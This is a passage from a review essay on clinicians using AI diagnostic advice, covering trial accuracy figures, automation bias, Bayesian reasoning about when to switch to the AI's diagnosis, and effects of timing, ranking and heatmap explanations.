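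With the suggestions on screen, physicians had the right diagnosis among their three in 75% of consultations, compared with 65% without them. The benefit was concentrated in the hardest quarter of cases, where it was 44 percentage points. In the easiest quarter, physicians did 8 points worse with the assistant. This pattern is expected, since on easy cases physicians have few errors to correct and many right answers to lose. The difference between hard and easy cases is probably exaggerated, though, because the researchers classed a case as hard if unassisted physicians in the same study had missed it. A case they missed through bad luck would therefore also seem to benefit from the assistant. At least one of the researchers was affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

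Medical students have gained more in some studies. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026), a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of students with the model were right and none of the others were. Advice could hardly lower accuracy on such a case, because no students diagnosed it correctly without the model.

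In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) had 185 second-year students rank possible diagnoses for one case before and after using an AI chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students, but here too some got worse: accuracy fell for 26, or one in seven, even though the students had just attended a lecture on what AI can and cannot do. Both the students who improved and those who got worse rated the chatbot as more influential than did those whose accuracy stayed the same. They seem to have known that it had changed their minds, but not whether the change was for the better. The study had no group that reconsidered the case without the chatbot, so some of the changes in both directions may be noise.

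### How much of the model's ability reaches the clinician?

The next table compares clinicians with the models they used. The figures for Goh and Everett are scores for the whole answer, and the others are shares of correct answers. In the study by McDuff and colleagues, the comparison group used internet search.

| Study | Model | Clinicians without it | Clinicians with it | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
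| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | GPT-4, customised | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% |
| McDuff and colleagues | Google model based on PaLM 2 | 44% | 52% | 59% |
| Chanda and colleagues | Llama-4 Scout with sources | 71% | 83% | 88% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5 | 37% | 58% | 77% |

In each of these studies, clinicians would have scored as well or better on average by submitting the model's answers unchanged. In the two studies that recorded how clinicians responded to right and wrong advice, more of their errors came from rejecting right advice than from accepting wrong advice. Chanda's physicians rejected right advice on 61 questions they had got wrong, and gave up a right answer for wrong advice on 17. In the nephrology trial, physicians left 93 wrong answers uncorrected although GPT-5 had the right diagnosis, and changed one right answer after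 a wrong suggestion.

These vignette results do not show that clinicians should defer to the model with real patients, because the model in a vignette works from a tidy summary that somebody else has prepared. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) examined 4,609 studies in *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*. According to Bentegeac and colleagues' summary of that review, models outperformed people in only a third of direct comparisons, and less often when the task was more realistic or the clinicians more experienced.

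Two meta-analyses have estimated the average benefit of giving clinicians a language model. Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy*, combined 15 studies with 498 physicians. The average effect was 0.20 on a scale very similar to Cohen's d, with a confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.29. That is small by convention, and smaller than the 0.32 that Friedman and colleagues reported for QMR and Iliad in 1999. The comparison favors the older systems, because Friedman and colleagues compared participants only with their own first answers. Even so, the average benefit is much smaller than one might expect from the improvement in the technology.

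Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, used stricter inclusion criteria and found only ten studies, most of which measured different outcomes. Two reported combined scores for diagnosis and management, with an average gain of 4.9 percentage points. But Wang and colleagues calculated that the effect in a new setting could plausibly range from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. They also had two studies of diagnostic accuracy alone, but the result was too imprecise to be useful.

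Both meta-analyses cover studies only up to June 2025, so they say little about newer models.

### Do stronger models make losses rarer, or harder to notice?

Clinicians can lose a correct diagnosis to wrong advice only when the model is wrong, and stronger models are wrong less often. Chanda and colleagues also ran CORA with other models on 2,207 dermatology questions. It was right on about 87% of them with Llama-4 Scout and 93% with GPT-5, which means about half as many errors with GPT-5. If those errors had been spread over the questions in the same way, and physicians had responded to them similarly, physicians would have lost about half as many correct answers to wrong advice.

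Clinicians might not respond in the same way, because people may check a tool less carefully once they have seen it succeed many times, and a stronger model may also give more convincing arguments for its wrong answers. In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) had eight models write second opinions on 190 difficult published cases. About 90% of the reports received full marks for coherent reasoning, but of the reports whose final conclusion was scored, 63% got 0 or 1 out of 3 for it. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the eight and newer than any model in the clinician trials, averaged almost full marks for coherence but only about 1.7 out of 3 for its conclusions.

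Another AI model assigned those marks, after the researchers had calibrated it against physicians' ratings. A report could lose marks for overstating its certainty as well as for a wrong diagnosis, so the marks are not error rates. But they suggest that a clinician cannot judge a conclusion by how well the reasoning reads.

Physicians still miss planted errors in advice from newer models. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, with deliberate errors in three of six vignettes. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the judgements of three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group without the ratings, presumably because the ratings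 exposed errors that physicians would otherwise have missed. Since the researchers wrote the errors, the trial does not show how convincing ChatGPT-5.1's own mistakes are.

A strong model's own mistakes may do less damage than planted ones, since they tend to occur in harder cases. None of these trials showed the same clinicians natural errors from an older and a newer model on cases of similar difficulty, which researchers would need to do to find out whether a stronger model's mistakes are harder to notice.

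Physicians will probably lose fewer correct answers overall with stronger models, even if the remaining errors are harder to notice. CORA was wrong on 9.2% of the questions that physicians had answered correctly, and physicians gave up their answer on 35% of those. If a stronger model were wrong on half as many, physicians would have to give up their answer on 71% of them to lose as many correct answers as before. If it were wrong on fewer than about 3.3%, they would lose fewer even if they followed every wrong suggestion. The risk that each remaining error is harder to catch is real but unmeasured, and it will become more difficult to measure as models improve. At an error rate of 3.3%, a study as large as Chanda's would yield only about 17 answers from which to calculate a retention rate.

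## Why do clinicians give up a correct diagnosis?

A clinician might give up a correct diagnosis because she trusts machines too much, because any suggestion sways her regardless of its source, or because the advice is usually right and following it is sensible. The evidence that clinicians trust machines too much is weak. Physicians did just as badly with wrong advice when they thought it came from a colleague, and in some experiments they gave AI less weight than its accuracy warranted. The other two explanations have better support, but most experiments cannot distinguish between them because they record whether a clinician switched, but not how sure she was or what she checked.

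### Wrong suggestions without a machine

In *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them*, Van den Berge, Mamede and colleagues (2012) gave 38 Dutch internal medicine residents a booklet of eight written cases. Each case had a suggested diagnosis above it, and the residents had 75 seconds to read the case and mark whether they agreed. The suggestions did not come from a machine, and four of them were wrong but plausible, such as Legionnaires' disease for a patient with another kind of pneumonia.

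According to the paper's text, the residents accepted 80% of the correct suggestions and 52% of the wrong ones. The 52% figure does not match the paper's average scores, which imply that the residents rejected about 2.3 of the four wrong suggestions and accepted about 41%.

In a pilot study, 15 similar participants diagnosed the same cases in the same time without suggestions. They got 82% right on the four cases that later came with wrong suggestions. The residents who saw those suggestions rejected only 59% of them, or 48% if the paper's text is right, and some of those who disagreed may not have known the right diagnosis either. The suggestions therefore seem to have made the residents lose at least 28% of their correct diagnoses, or at least 41% if the text is right. Chanda's physicians gave up 35% of their correct diagnoses after wrong advice from a language model. The tasks were very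 different and the pilot was tiny, but a printed suggestion seems to have done about as much damage as AI advice with citations.

The order of the suggestions made no clear difference. Half of the residents saw the four correct suggestions first. If a run of good advice makes people careless, these residents should then have accepted more of the wrong ones. They rejected slightly more (2.5 of four, against 2.2 for residents who started with the wrong suggestions), a difference that could easily be chance. But four cases may be too few to build up trust. The residents also disagreed with one in five of the correct suggestions, so they may not have noticed that all four were correct.

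### The same advice under two labels

Advice from people can mislead clinicians, but advice from machines might mislead them more. To test this, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, had human experts write all the advice, but told some physicians it came from an AI and others it came from an experienced radiologist. The participants were 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who read chest X-rays less often. Each diagnosed eight X-rays, six with accurate advice and two with inaccurate advice.

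Radiologists were about 40 percentage points less accurate when the advice was inaccurate, and the other physicians were 38 points less accurate. Labeling the advice as coming from an AI made no significant difference in either group. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they believed an AI had produced it, but they followed it just as much. Asking clinicians whether they trust AI may therefore reveal little about whether they will follow its advice.

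Gaube and colleagues suggest that the advice anchored physicians to one diagnosis and led them to look for findings that fitted it. In the invented endocarditis case, a physician who has just read "myeloma" might notice the back pain and anaemia but overlook the murmur, no matter who suggested myeloma.

They also call physicians "susceptible" if they misdiagnosed both X-rays that came with inaccurate advice, as 28% of radiologists and 42% of the other physicians did. Two X-rays are too few to identify a type of person. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of getting each X-ray right, we would expect 25% to get both wrong and 25% to get both right. The observed shares were both 28%. Some of the errors would also have happened without any advice, but the experiment had no unaided readings from which to estimate how many.

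*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) reports a second experiment that used the same two labels but gave only correct advice. Accuracy was about 3% higher among radiologists and 4% higher among the other physicians when the advice was labeled as coming from an AI. The difference was statistically significant for all 222 physicians together but not for either group alone. Radiologists no longer rated AI advice as worse, and they were slightly more confident in their diagnoses when they thought an AI agreed with them.

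Attitudes to AI may have changed between the two experiments, or the small differences may be noise. Research outside medicine is also inconclusive. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites studies in which people tolerated a machine's errors less than a person's and others in which they relied on machines more. The label experiments do show, at least for advice on chest X-rays, that believing the advice came from an AI does not account for most of a 40-point drop.

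### An AI prediction and a familiar test

A different comparison, in *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026), found that physicians gave AI too little weight. The researchers gave 372 Danish primary care physicians six vignettes of patients who might have a urinary tract infection. For each patient, the physicians estimated the probability of infection, saw a positive or negative result, and estimated it again. The researchers told half of the physicians that the result came from an AI tool, and the other half that it came from a urine dipstick, a test they use routinely. They described the two as equally accurate, detecting 80% of infections and giving a negative result for 60% of patients without one.

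With those figures, a positive result doubles the odds of infection and a negative one divides them by three. A physician who starts with an estimate of 50% should raise it to 67% or lower it to 25%, whichever tool produced the result. But physicians changed their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result and about 11 after an AI result, or 41% less. In the AI group, 34% barely changed their estimates in most of their vignettes, compared with 7% in the dipstick group. When asked why, they tended to express general doubts, such as "I don't trust AI yet".

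Physicians who did use the AI handled its positive results much like positive dipsticks, but they gave too little weight to its negative results. For a test of this kind, negative results are more informative than positive ones. Physicians learn in training that a negative dipstick is good for ruling out infection, and they adjusted correctly for it, but they treated positive and negative AI results as equally informative. They were 15 percentage points less likely to cancel a planned antibiotic after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

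The study compared a new AI tool with a familiar test, so the physicians may have distrusted the AI because it was new rather than because it was a machine. They might trust a language model that explains its answers and has a strong reputation more than a hypothetical tool that prints "positive". The vignettes also had no correct answers, so they could not show physicians giving up a correct diagnosis.

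In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that the predictions did not improve their performance on average. Some economists call this underweighting automation neglect, the reverse of automation bias.

Both experiments also found that physicians tend to count the same evidence twice, which can make them trust an AI too much. In three further vignettes, Huang's physicians saw a dipstick result and an AI result that agreed. Some read on every screen that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account, so the dipstick added little or nothing. They should have changed their estimates by about 7 percentage points less than physicians whose two results were independent, but they changed them just as much. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists likewise treated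 the AI's prediction as independent of what they had seen. The same mistake is easy to make with a language model, whose opinion is usually based on the vignette the physician has just read.

### When switching is the reasonable choice

Clinicians can give up a correct diagnosis without making a mistake. Suppose only two diagnoses, A and B, are possible. A clinician is 70% sure of A, and an adviser who is right in 80% of such cases suggests B. If her confidence is accurate, then of every 100 patients about whom she is this sure, 70 have A and 30 have B.

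| | Adviser suggests A | Adviser suggests B |
|---|---|---|
| **Patient has A (70)** | 56 | 14 |
| **Patient has B (30)** | 6 | 24 |

The adviser suggests B in 38 cases, and B is correct in 24 of them. The probability of B is therefore 24 / 38, or 63%. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer:

(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.63

She should switch. If she does so in all 38 cases, she corrects 24 diagnoses, gives up 14 correct ones, and raises her accuracy from 70% to 80%. Her retention rate is zero, because she gives up A every time the adviser wrongly contradicts it. That makes her look gullible, but she cannot do better unless something in the cases helps her tell the 14 she had right from the 24 she had wrong.

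When there are two possible diagnoses, a clinician should keep her own if her confidence in it exceeds the adviser's accuracy on such cases, and otherwise switch to the adviser's. If she had been 90% sure of A, the same advice would have raised the probability of B to only 31%, and she should have kept A. Perfectly rational clinicians could therefore have almost any retention rate, depending on how many of their correct diagnoses they held with more confidence than the adviser's accuracy. So the retention rate of Chanda's physicians does not show by itself whether they trusted CORA too much. When only one of the physician and CORA was right, it was CORA in 171 of 219 cases (78%), so a physician with no other information would have done well to side with it. According to Medical Economics, an August 2026 essay in JAMA argues more broadly that where AI alone is consistently better than people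 alone, it is also better than people working with AI.

This defence of switching depends on the adviser's accuracy in cases where the clinician is unsure, and those tend to be hard for the adviser too. If the adviser is right in only 65% of them, the probability of B is 44%, and the clinician should keep A. She may also know something the adviser does not. In the endocarditis example, the second physician knew about the murmur but had not entered it, so he had little reason to give much weight to the program's omission of endocarditis.

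Updating also justifies moving a diagnosis down the list more readily than deleting it. In the two-diagnosis example, A still has a 37% chance of being correct. If A is endocarditis, a sensible physician will order blood cultures even though she now thinks B is more likely. If an experiment allows only one answer, her switch from A to B counts as a loss when A is correct. But Berner's residents sometimes dropped the correct diagnosis after using QMR even though they had room to keep it. Reasonable updating is a poor explanation for those losses, unless QMR's output made the correct diagnosis look very unlikely.

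### What would count as evidence of bias?

To show bias, researchers must find clinicians switching when the advice did not justify it. To judge that, they need to know how sure each clinician was beforehand and how accurate the clinician believed the adviser to be. Most of the diagnostic experiments lack at least one of these measurements. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) points out that when people do not know how a recommendation was produced, Bayes' theorem gives no single correct response without further assumptions.

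Their own experiment shows one way people can depart from reasonable updating. They asked 377 US residents to judge from photographs whether people were over 21, and then to revise their estimates after seeing an AI's recommendation. When the AI contradicted them, participants who were nearly certain changed their estimates more than participants who were unsure, even among those who knew the AI's accuracy. They should have changed them less. If an adviser who is right 80% of the time disagrees, someone who is 95% sure should fall to 83%, a change of 12 points, while someone at 50% should move by 30. Clinicians who behaved like the participants would give up the diagnoses they had most reason to keep. But the participants were not clinicians, and some may have dragged the slider to one end without being that sure.

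Following advice too often and following it on the wrong occasions are different errors. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates them by calculating how well a rational person would do if she followed the AI as often as the participant did. If she would do much better than the participant, the participant's main problem is telling good advice from bad. If she could do better only by following the AI more or less often, the problem is how much the participant trusts it. A clinician with the right amount of trust can still follow the wrong suggestions, although the word "bias" suggests that the amount of trust is the problem.

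Evidence of poor checking would also count, but researchers can't get it from a table of diagnoses before and after a suggestion. They have to watch clinicians decide or ask them to think aloud.

### How clinicians check advice, or fail to

In *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions*, Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues asked 68 novices (medical students and physicians in their first year of practice) and 12 experienced radiologists to think aloud while diagnosing lung scans. Participants decided whether each of three patients had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways. For two of the patients, the screen also showed a table of lung measurements and a recommendation, supposedly from an AI, of "COPD" or "NO COPD". One of the two recommendations was wrong. The scan and measurements always pointed to the correct diagnosis, so participants could have caught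 the error by checking them.

In the main experiment, 47 novices saw all the information at once. They were right 77% of the time without advice, 90% with correct advice and 55% with wrong advice. The researchers judged from the recordings that 36 of the 44 novices who noticed the wrong advice had first leaned towards the correct diagnosis. Only 24 of the 44 ended with it, so at least 12 of the 36 (a third) abandoned it.

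Participants usually looked no further when the advice agreed with them. Most had already looked at the scan and the measurements, but some started from the recommendation and never formed their own view. In one case, the AI diagnosed COPD in a healthy patient. After reading this diagnosis, a novice noticed that part of the lung looked fairly normal and that the dark areas were less extensive than in the previous patient, and concluded that this was a milder case of COPD. A study that records only changed answers would miss this kind of error, because the novice had made no earlier diagnosis to change.

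When the AI's advice contradicted them, some participants chose a diagnosis by asking themselves whether they or the AI was more likely to be right, without looking at the patient's data again. A few dismissed the AI, but more of the novices deferred to it. One of these novices had correctly recognised COPD, but said afterwards, "And then I was just uncertain, who's right now, me or the tool?" She reasoned that she was no expert, that she would ask one if she could, and that for now she would go with the tool.

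Others went back to the data, but only to support one side. Some rechecked the findings behind their first impression and ignored the rest. Some looked for a way to agree with the AI. One had seen several signs of COPD before reading the AI's answer, "NO COPD". He settled on emphysema, a kind of lung damage that is often part of COPD, because that diagnosis let him accept the AI's answer without calling the patient healthy. Others looked for a reason the AI was wrong. One of them blamed a single measurement that didn't seem to fit. This led her to the right answer, but she could have explained away correct advice just as easily. Only some participants tested both their own diagnosis and the AI's against all the data. Jussupow and colleagues found that only this response worked whether the advice was right or wrong.

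The researchers treat deferring to the AI as a failure of reasoning, which is a little harsh. Their introductory video had told participants that the AI was 90% accurate, although half of its recommendations were wrong. If a novice is 77% sure of a diagnosis and a 90% accurate adviser contradicts her, she should put the probability of the other diagnosis at 73%. Novices who deferred to the AI had made roughly this calculation, using the false accuracy figure the researchers gave them. The researchers estimate that if the AI had been 90% accurate, novices using it would have been right 87% of the time, ten percentage points more than when they worked alone.

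The criticism of their checking is fairer. The evidence was on the screen, and looking at it again would have taken perhaps a minute. Checking takes time, as the researchers acknowledge, and a busy radiologist cannot reopen every case in which software disagrees with her. But a second look is most likely to help when there is such a disagreement.

A 2026 study of radiology residents reading mammograms, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, suggests that both kinds of response are common in practice. Residents gave their reasons whenever they changed a category after seeing an AI's output. The reasons were split fairly evenly between noticing something they had overlooked after the AI drew attention to it, trusting the AI more than their own first judgement, and other or unclear reasons. People do not always explain their own decisions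 accurately, so the exact split may not mean much.

In the COPD study, experience affected the kinds of mistakes participants made more than how often they made them. The 12 experienced radiologists never based a diagnosis on the AI's recommendation alone, but they more often ignored it when it was right. They also tended to look for a diagnosis that fitted both their own view and the AI's recommendation. Ten of the 12 were right without advice, ten with correct advice and eight with wrong advice. With so few people, these figures are compatible with almost any effect of experience.

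### Is "automation bias" the right name?

These results are relevant to a dispute about the trial in Pakistan. Physicians who received ChatGPT recommendations with planted errors scored lower than those who received unaltered ones. The paper's title attributes the difference to automation bias, but Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) object that the result resembles the effect of any wrong information. If so, a mistaken referral letter might have lowered the scores just as much, and the finding would provide little evidence about automation.

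The experiments by van den Berge and Gaube support this objection. The trial cannot test it, because no group received the same errors from a human source. The trial also had no group of unaided clinicians, so it cannot show whether a clinician and a language model together do better than human reasoning alone. Zwaan and Rodman argue that this is the comparison that matters, according to *Human-AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models*, a summary of their essay.

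There is still a reasonable case for calling this automation bias. The usual definition does not require a colleague's advice to have less influence than a machine's, and clinicians who over-trust every source also over-trust machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that users may follow wrong automated advice because they overlook signs of an error or because they think the system's judgement is better than their own. The physicians in the trial had training in AI, the errors were clinically significant, and they could check the advice against the vignettes. A language model can also give a plausible wrong answer to every physician who asks the same question, which no single colleague can do, so a name for the problem may be useful even if the psychology is ordinary.

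But that case assumes that the physicians gave the advice too much weight, which the trial did not measure. In their later trial, Qazi and colleagues define automation bias as the uncritical acceptance of automated output. A lower score after bad advice does not show this, because a physician could have read a recommendation carefully, compared it with the vignette, remembered that ChatGPT is usually right, and followed it. Physicians without a language model did poorly in the same group's earlier trial, so deferring would often have been a sensible choice. To show uncritical acceptance of automated output, the researchers would have to give some physicians the same flawed text labelled as a colleague's opinion, and record how sure the physicians were before they read it and what they checked afterwards.

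## Do timing, ranking and explanations change the result?

Timing, ranking and explanations can affect how often clinicians follow advice, but there is little evidence that they help clinicians tell right advice from wrong. In two trials, GPs became more accurate when they saw a list of possible diagnoses before questioning the patient, although every list in the British trial included the correct diagnosis. Heatmaps did little to stop a biased AI from misleading hospital clinicians. Written reasoning improved radiologists' accuracy in one experiment, but radiologists who saw it followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who didn't.

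A design that only makes advice more influential raises the adoption rate and lowers the retention rate. Suppose clinicians are right in 70 of 100 cases unaided, and a new layout makes them 20 percentage points more likely to switch whenever the advice contradicts them. If the advice is right 80% of the time, and its errors are independent of theirs, then the advice is right and the clinicians wrong in 24 cases, and the reverse is true in 14. The new layout therefore adds about five corrections and three losses. If the advice is right only 60% of the time, the layout adds about four corrections and six losses. Making advice more influential in this way helps only when the advice is more accurate than the clinicians. A layout that raised both the adoption rate and the retention rate would help however accurate the advice was.

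### Answering first or seeing suggestions first

A clinician who answers before seeing the advice has to form her own view, so she will notice when the advice differs from it. Some novices in the COPD study by Jussupow and colleagues started from the AI's recommendation and never formed their own view. Writing down an answer may also make a clinician slower to give it up. In the invented endocarditis case, a physician who has written "endocarditis" must cross it out to follow a program that suggests myeloma. But she might be just as reluctant to cross out a wrong diagnosis.

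*Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* bases its case for early suggestions on how doctors question patients. They think of a few possible diagnoses within seconds, and those first ideas guide what they ask and how they interpret the answers. A GP who suspects irritable bowel syndrome may never ask the question that would point to ovarian cancer. If a suggestion comes at the end of the consultation, the GP may lack the information that would support it or may already have explained that information away.

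The trial tested this with 297 British GPs and nine simulated patients who had chest pain, abdominal pain or breathlessness. In each case, a condition more common than the correct diagnosis could explain some of the symptoms. The GPs read a short introduction and then asked whatever they liked, while a researcher on the phone displayed the answers on their screens. Before asking questions, one group saw a list of possible diagnoses for at least 20 seconds. The researchers had produced these lists, which had an average of 17 diagnoses, by entering the patient's background and main complaint into DXplain. A second group gave a diagnosis first, then saw the suggestions that their questions had not ruled out, and could ask more questions or change their answer. A control group saw no suggestions.

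GPs who saw the list early diagnosed 69% of cases correctly, compared with 65% for those who saw it late and 63% for the control group, which saw no list. The odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.31 times as high with the early list as with no list (confidence interval 1.03 to 1.66). That is about one extra correct diagnosis for every 17 patients, but the confidence interval for this estimate runs from one in 9 to one in 146.

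Kostopoulou, Lionis and colleagues (2015), in *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of family physicians*, repeated the trial with 150 Greek doctors and found a larger benefit from early suggestions, with the odds of a correct diagnosis 1.67 times as high as in the control group. Combining the two trials gave an odds ratio of 1.40 (1.13 to 1.67). In both countries, doctors who saw the list late rarely changed their diagnosis, so late lists had little chance to improve or worsen accuracy.

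These trials are good evidence that an early list is better than no list, but weaker evidence that it is better than a late one. The main comparisons were with the control group, and the confidence intervals for accuracy in the British early and late groups overlap (66% to 73% and 62% to 70%). It is also unclear why early lists help. If they work by changing what doctors ask, doctors who receive them might be expected to ask more questions. The British groups did not differ detectably in how many questions they asked or how long they took, but they may have asked different questions.

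The British trial also could not measure what happens when a list omits the right diagnosis, because the researchers included it in every list. A small simulator trial, *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, gives some idea of the risk. Of the 21 physicians who received no suggested diagnosis, 20 reached the right one (95%), compared with 15 of the 23 who were first given a wrong one (65%). Six of those 23 settled on the wrong diagnosis they had been given, pulmonary embolism. An early suggestion can therefore mislead as well as help, but the effect of an incomplete list may be smaller than this trial found. The researchers stopped the trial early because the difference was so large, and trials stopped for this reason tend to overestimate effects. A single named diagnosis is also more suggestive than one item on a list of 17.

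### Why might an early list help?

Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues (2022) looked for the reason in three online experiments with British family doctors, reported in *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*. They expected a list to make doctors doubt their first idea, seek more information and change their minds more often. In the first experiment, 194 doctors changed their diagnosis in 50% of cases with a list and 47% without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some complained that the list of 18 or 23 entries was long and confusing.

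The second experiment used shorter lists of 12 diagnoses and let 248 doctors request up to seven more facts about each patient, which the researchers had written to favour no particular diagnosis. Doctors who had seen a list rated the facts as slightly more supportive of their first diagnosis, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Most of them had found their own diagnosis on the list, which may have reassured them that they were right.

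To test this idea, Kourtidis and colleagues recruited new doctors and removed the most likely diagnosis from the list. They then compared doctors in both experiments who had started with that diagnosis.

| What doctors saw | Changed their diagnosis |
|---|---|
| No list | 18.0% |
| List that included their own diagnosis | 9.4% |
| List that left out their own diagnosis | 18.9% |

A list may therefore make doctors more likely to keep a diagnosis just by including it. This would apply to right and wrong diagnoses alike, and a long list includes many of both. The evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to the two kinds of list, and those who saw their own diagnosis listed had already worked through another patient. The extra facts also did not establish which diagnosis was correct, so it is impossible to tell whether changing a diagnosis would have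 improved it.

The 2022 experiments tested something slightly different from the earlier trials, so the results do not conflict. Doctors had to enter a diagnosis and rate their certainty before they saw the list, whereas the early group in the British trial saw the list without first committing to a diagnosis. The 2022 list came early in the consultation but after the doctor's first answer, so it partly resembled the late lists that doctors had mostly ignored. Kourtidis and colleagues acknowledge that asking for an early diagnosis may have made doctors less willing to change it.

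### When the order changes the advice

When the advice comes from a language model, the order in which the physician and the model answer can affect the advice itself. Everett and colleagues randomly assigned physicians to see GPT-4's analysis before or after giving their own answers. Those who saw it first scored 3.0 percentage points higher overall, a difference that could be due to chance (confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). The trial was large enough to detect a difference of 10 points but could easily have missed a smaller one.

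On the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). These decisions matter most to a patient, but they account for only 4 of the 19 points. The result is also less certain than it looks. The researchers compared several outcomes, which makes a chance difference more likely, and their test for this one treated cases as independent, although each physician contributed about four.

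The physicians who answered first also received less independent advice, because the model tended to repeat the diagnoses and next steps they had entered. In sampled cases, the model's own analysis included all of the physician's recommendations 52% of the time when it had seen them, compared with 24% when it had not. The model also failed to display its table of agreements and disagreements in about 10% of the cases where physicians answered first. These problems could explain why that group did worse, even if answering first does no harm in itself.

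A simple remedy would be to give the model only the vignette and hide its analysis until the physician has answered. Neither group in Everett's trial worked this way. The study by Xu and colleagues came closer, because its image classifier judged the photograph alone. In that study, whether people saw the AI's prediction before or after giving their own answer made no overall difference to accuracy. However, more of those who saw the prediction first got every case wrong when the AI was wrong. Seeing it first may therefore have both corrected and caused more errors, with the two effects offsetting each other.

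The timing of a suggestion seems to matter most when the clinician still has to gather information. In the British and Greek trials, an early list could change what a doctor asked next. In Everett's trial and most image studies, clinicians had the whole case from the start, so a suggestion could only change how they interpreted it.

### Does a higher place on the list help?

Ranking a list saves time and shows clinicians which diagnoses the program rates as most likely. It should therefore lead clinicians to adopt the right diagnosis more often when it is near the top, but a wrong diagnosis there may draw their attention away from a right one further down.

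Berner and colleagues (2003) examined ranking with the 70 residents who used QMR. They had chosen cases for which QMR, used as well as possible, would list the correct diagnosis among its first 20 suggestions. They saved the last screen each resident looked at and counted a diagnosis as prominent if it was in the top ten. Changes in the residents' answers were related to whether the correct diagnosis was prominent.

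The rank of the correct diagnosis depended on what the resident had entered, so this result does not prove that prominence itself made the difference. A resident who enters the murmur moves endocarditis up the list, but is also more willing to accept it wherever it appears. A fairer test would show residents the same suggestions for the same case and randomly vary only the position of the correct diagnosis.

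The skin-lesion study by Tschandl and colleagues came closer to that test. When the researchers rearranged the AI's probabilities to put a wrong diagnosis first, participants did worse than they had unaided. The images and the seven possible diagnoses stayed the same, so the change in the AI's output must have caused most of the harm. But participants saw a percentage beside each diagnosis, so the study cannot separate the effect of a high probability from the effect of being first.

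A list can help even if it isn't ranked. In the British trial, the researchers shuffled the suggestions for each GP because they feared doctors would ignore the lower entries, and the early list still improved accuracy. However, the GPs had to keep the list on screen for 20 seconds and confirm they had read it, which a busy doctor might not tolerate in every consultation.

### Can a heatmap expose a biased model?

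Explanations are supposed to let clinicians check what a prediction is based on. If an AI diagnoses pneumonia because of something irrelevant in an X-ray, a heatmap highlighting that area should lead the clinician to ignore the diagnosis. An effective explanation would raise the retention rate without making clinicians reject good advice.

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the effect of explanations in a randomised study published in JAMA in 2023. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states, according to The Hospitalist. They read vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or COPD was the cause. HealthDay (2023) reports that two vignettes came without AI predictions, to measure the clinicians' unaided accuracy. Six others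 included AI predictions, and 226 clinicians saw these with explanations while 231 saw them without.

Some predictions came from a standard model and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Unlike unrelated planted errors, a biased model's mistakes follow a pattern that an attentive user could in principle learn to recognise.

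| AI predictions | Change without explanations | Change with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard model** | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| **Biased model** | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Clinicians' unaided accuracy was 73%, so the biased predictions reduced their correct diagnoses by about 15%. Explanations reduced the loss by about 2 percentage points, which could be due to chance (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Even if the true reduction were 7.2 points, more than a third of the loss would remain. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) likewise summarises the result as showing that explanations did not mitigate the harm.

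University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. This was a warning, but a heatmap only marks an area of the image. A clinician who sees colour over the bones still has to work out that the model is responding to signs of age, and that this makes its diagnosis unreliable. A heatmap that highlights the lungs is even harder to judge, because a model can use the relevant part of the image and still give the wrong diagnosis.

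Heatmaps also seem to add little when the AI is mostly right. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and then to 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap. The second rise was not statistically significant.

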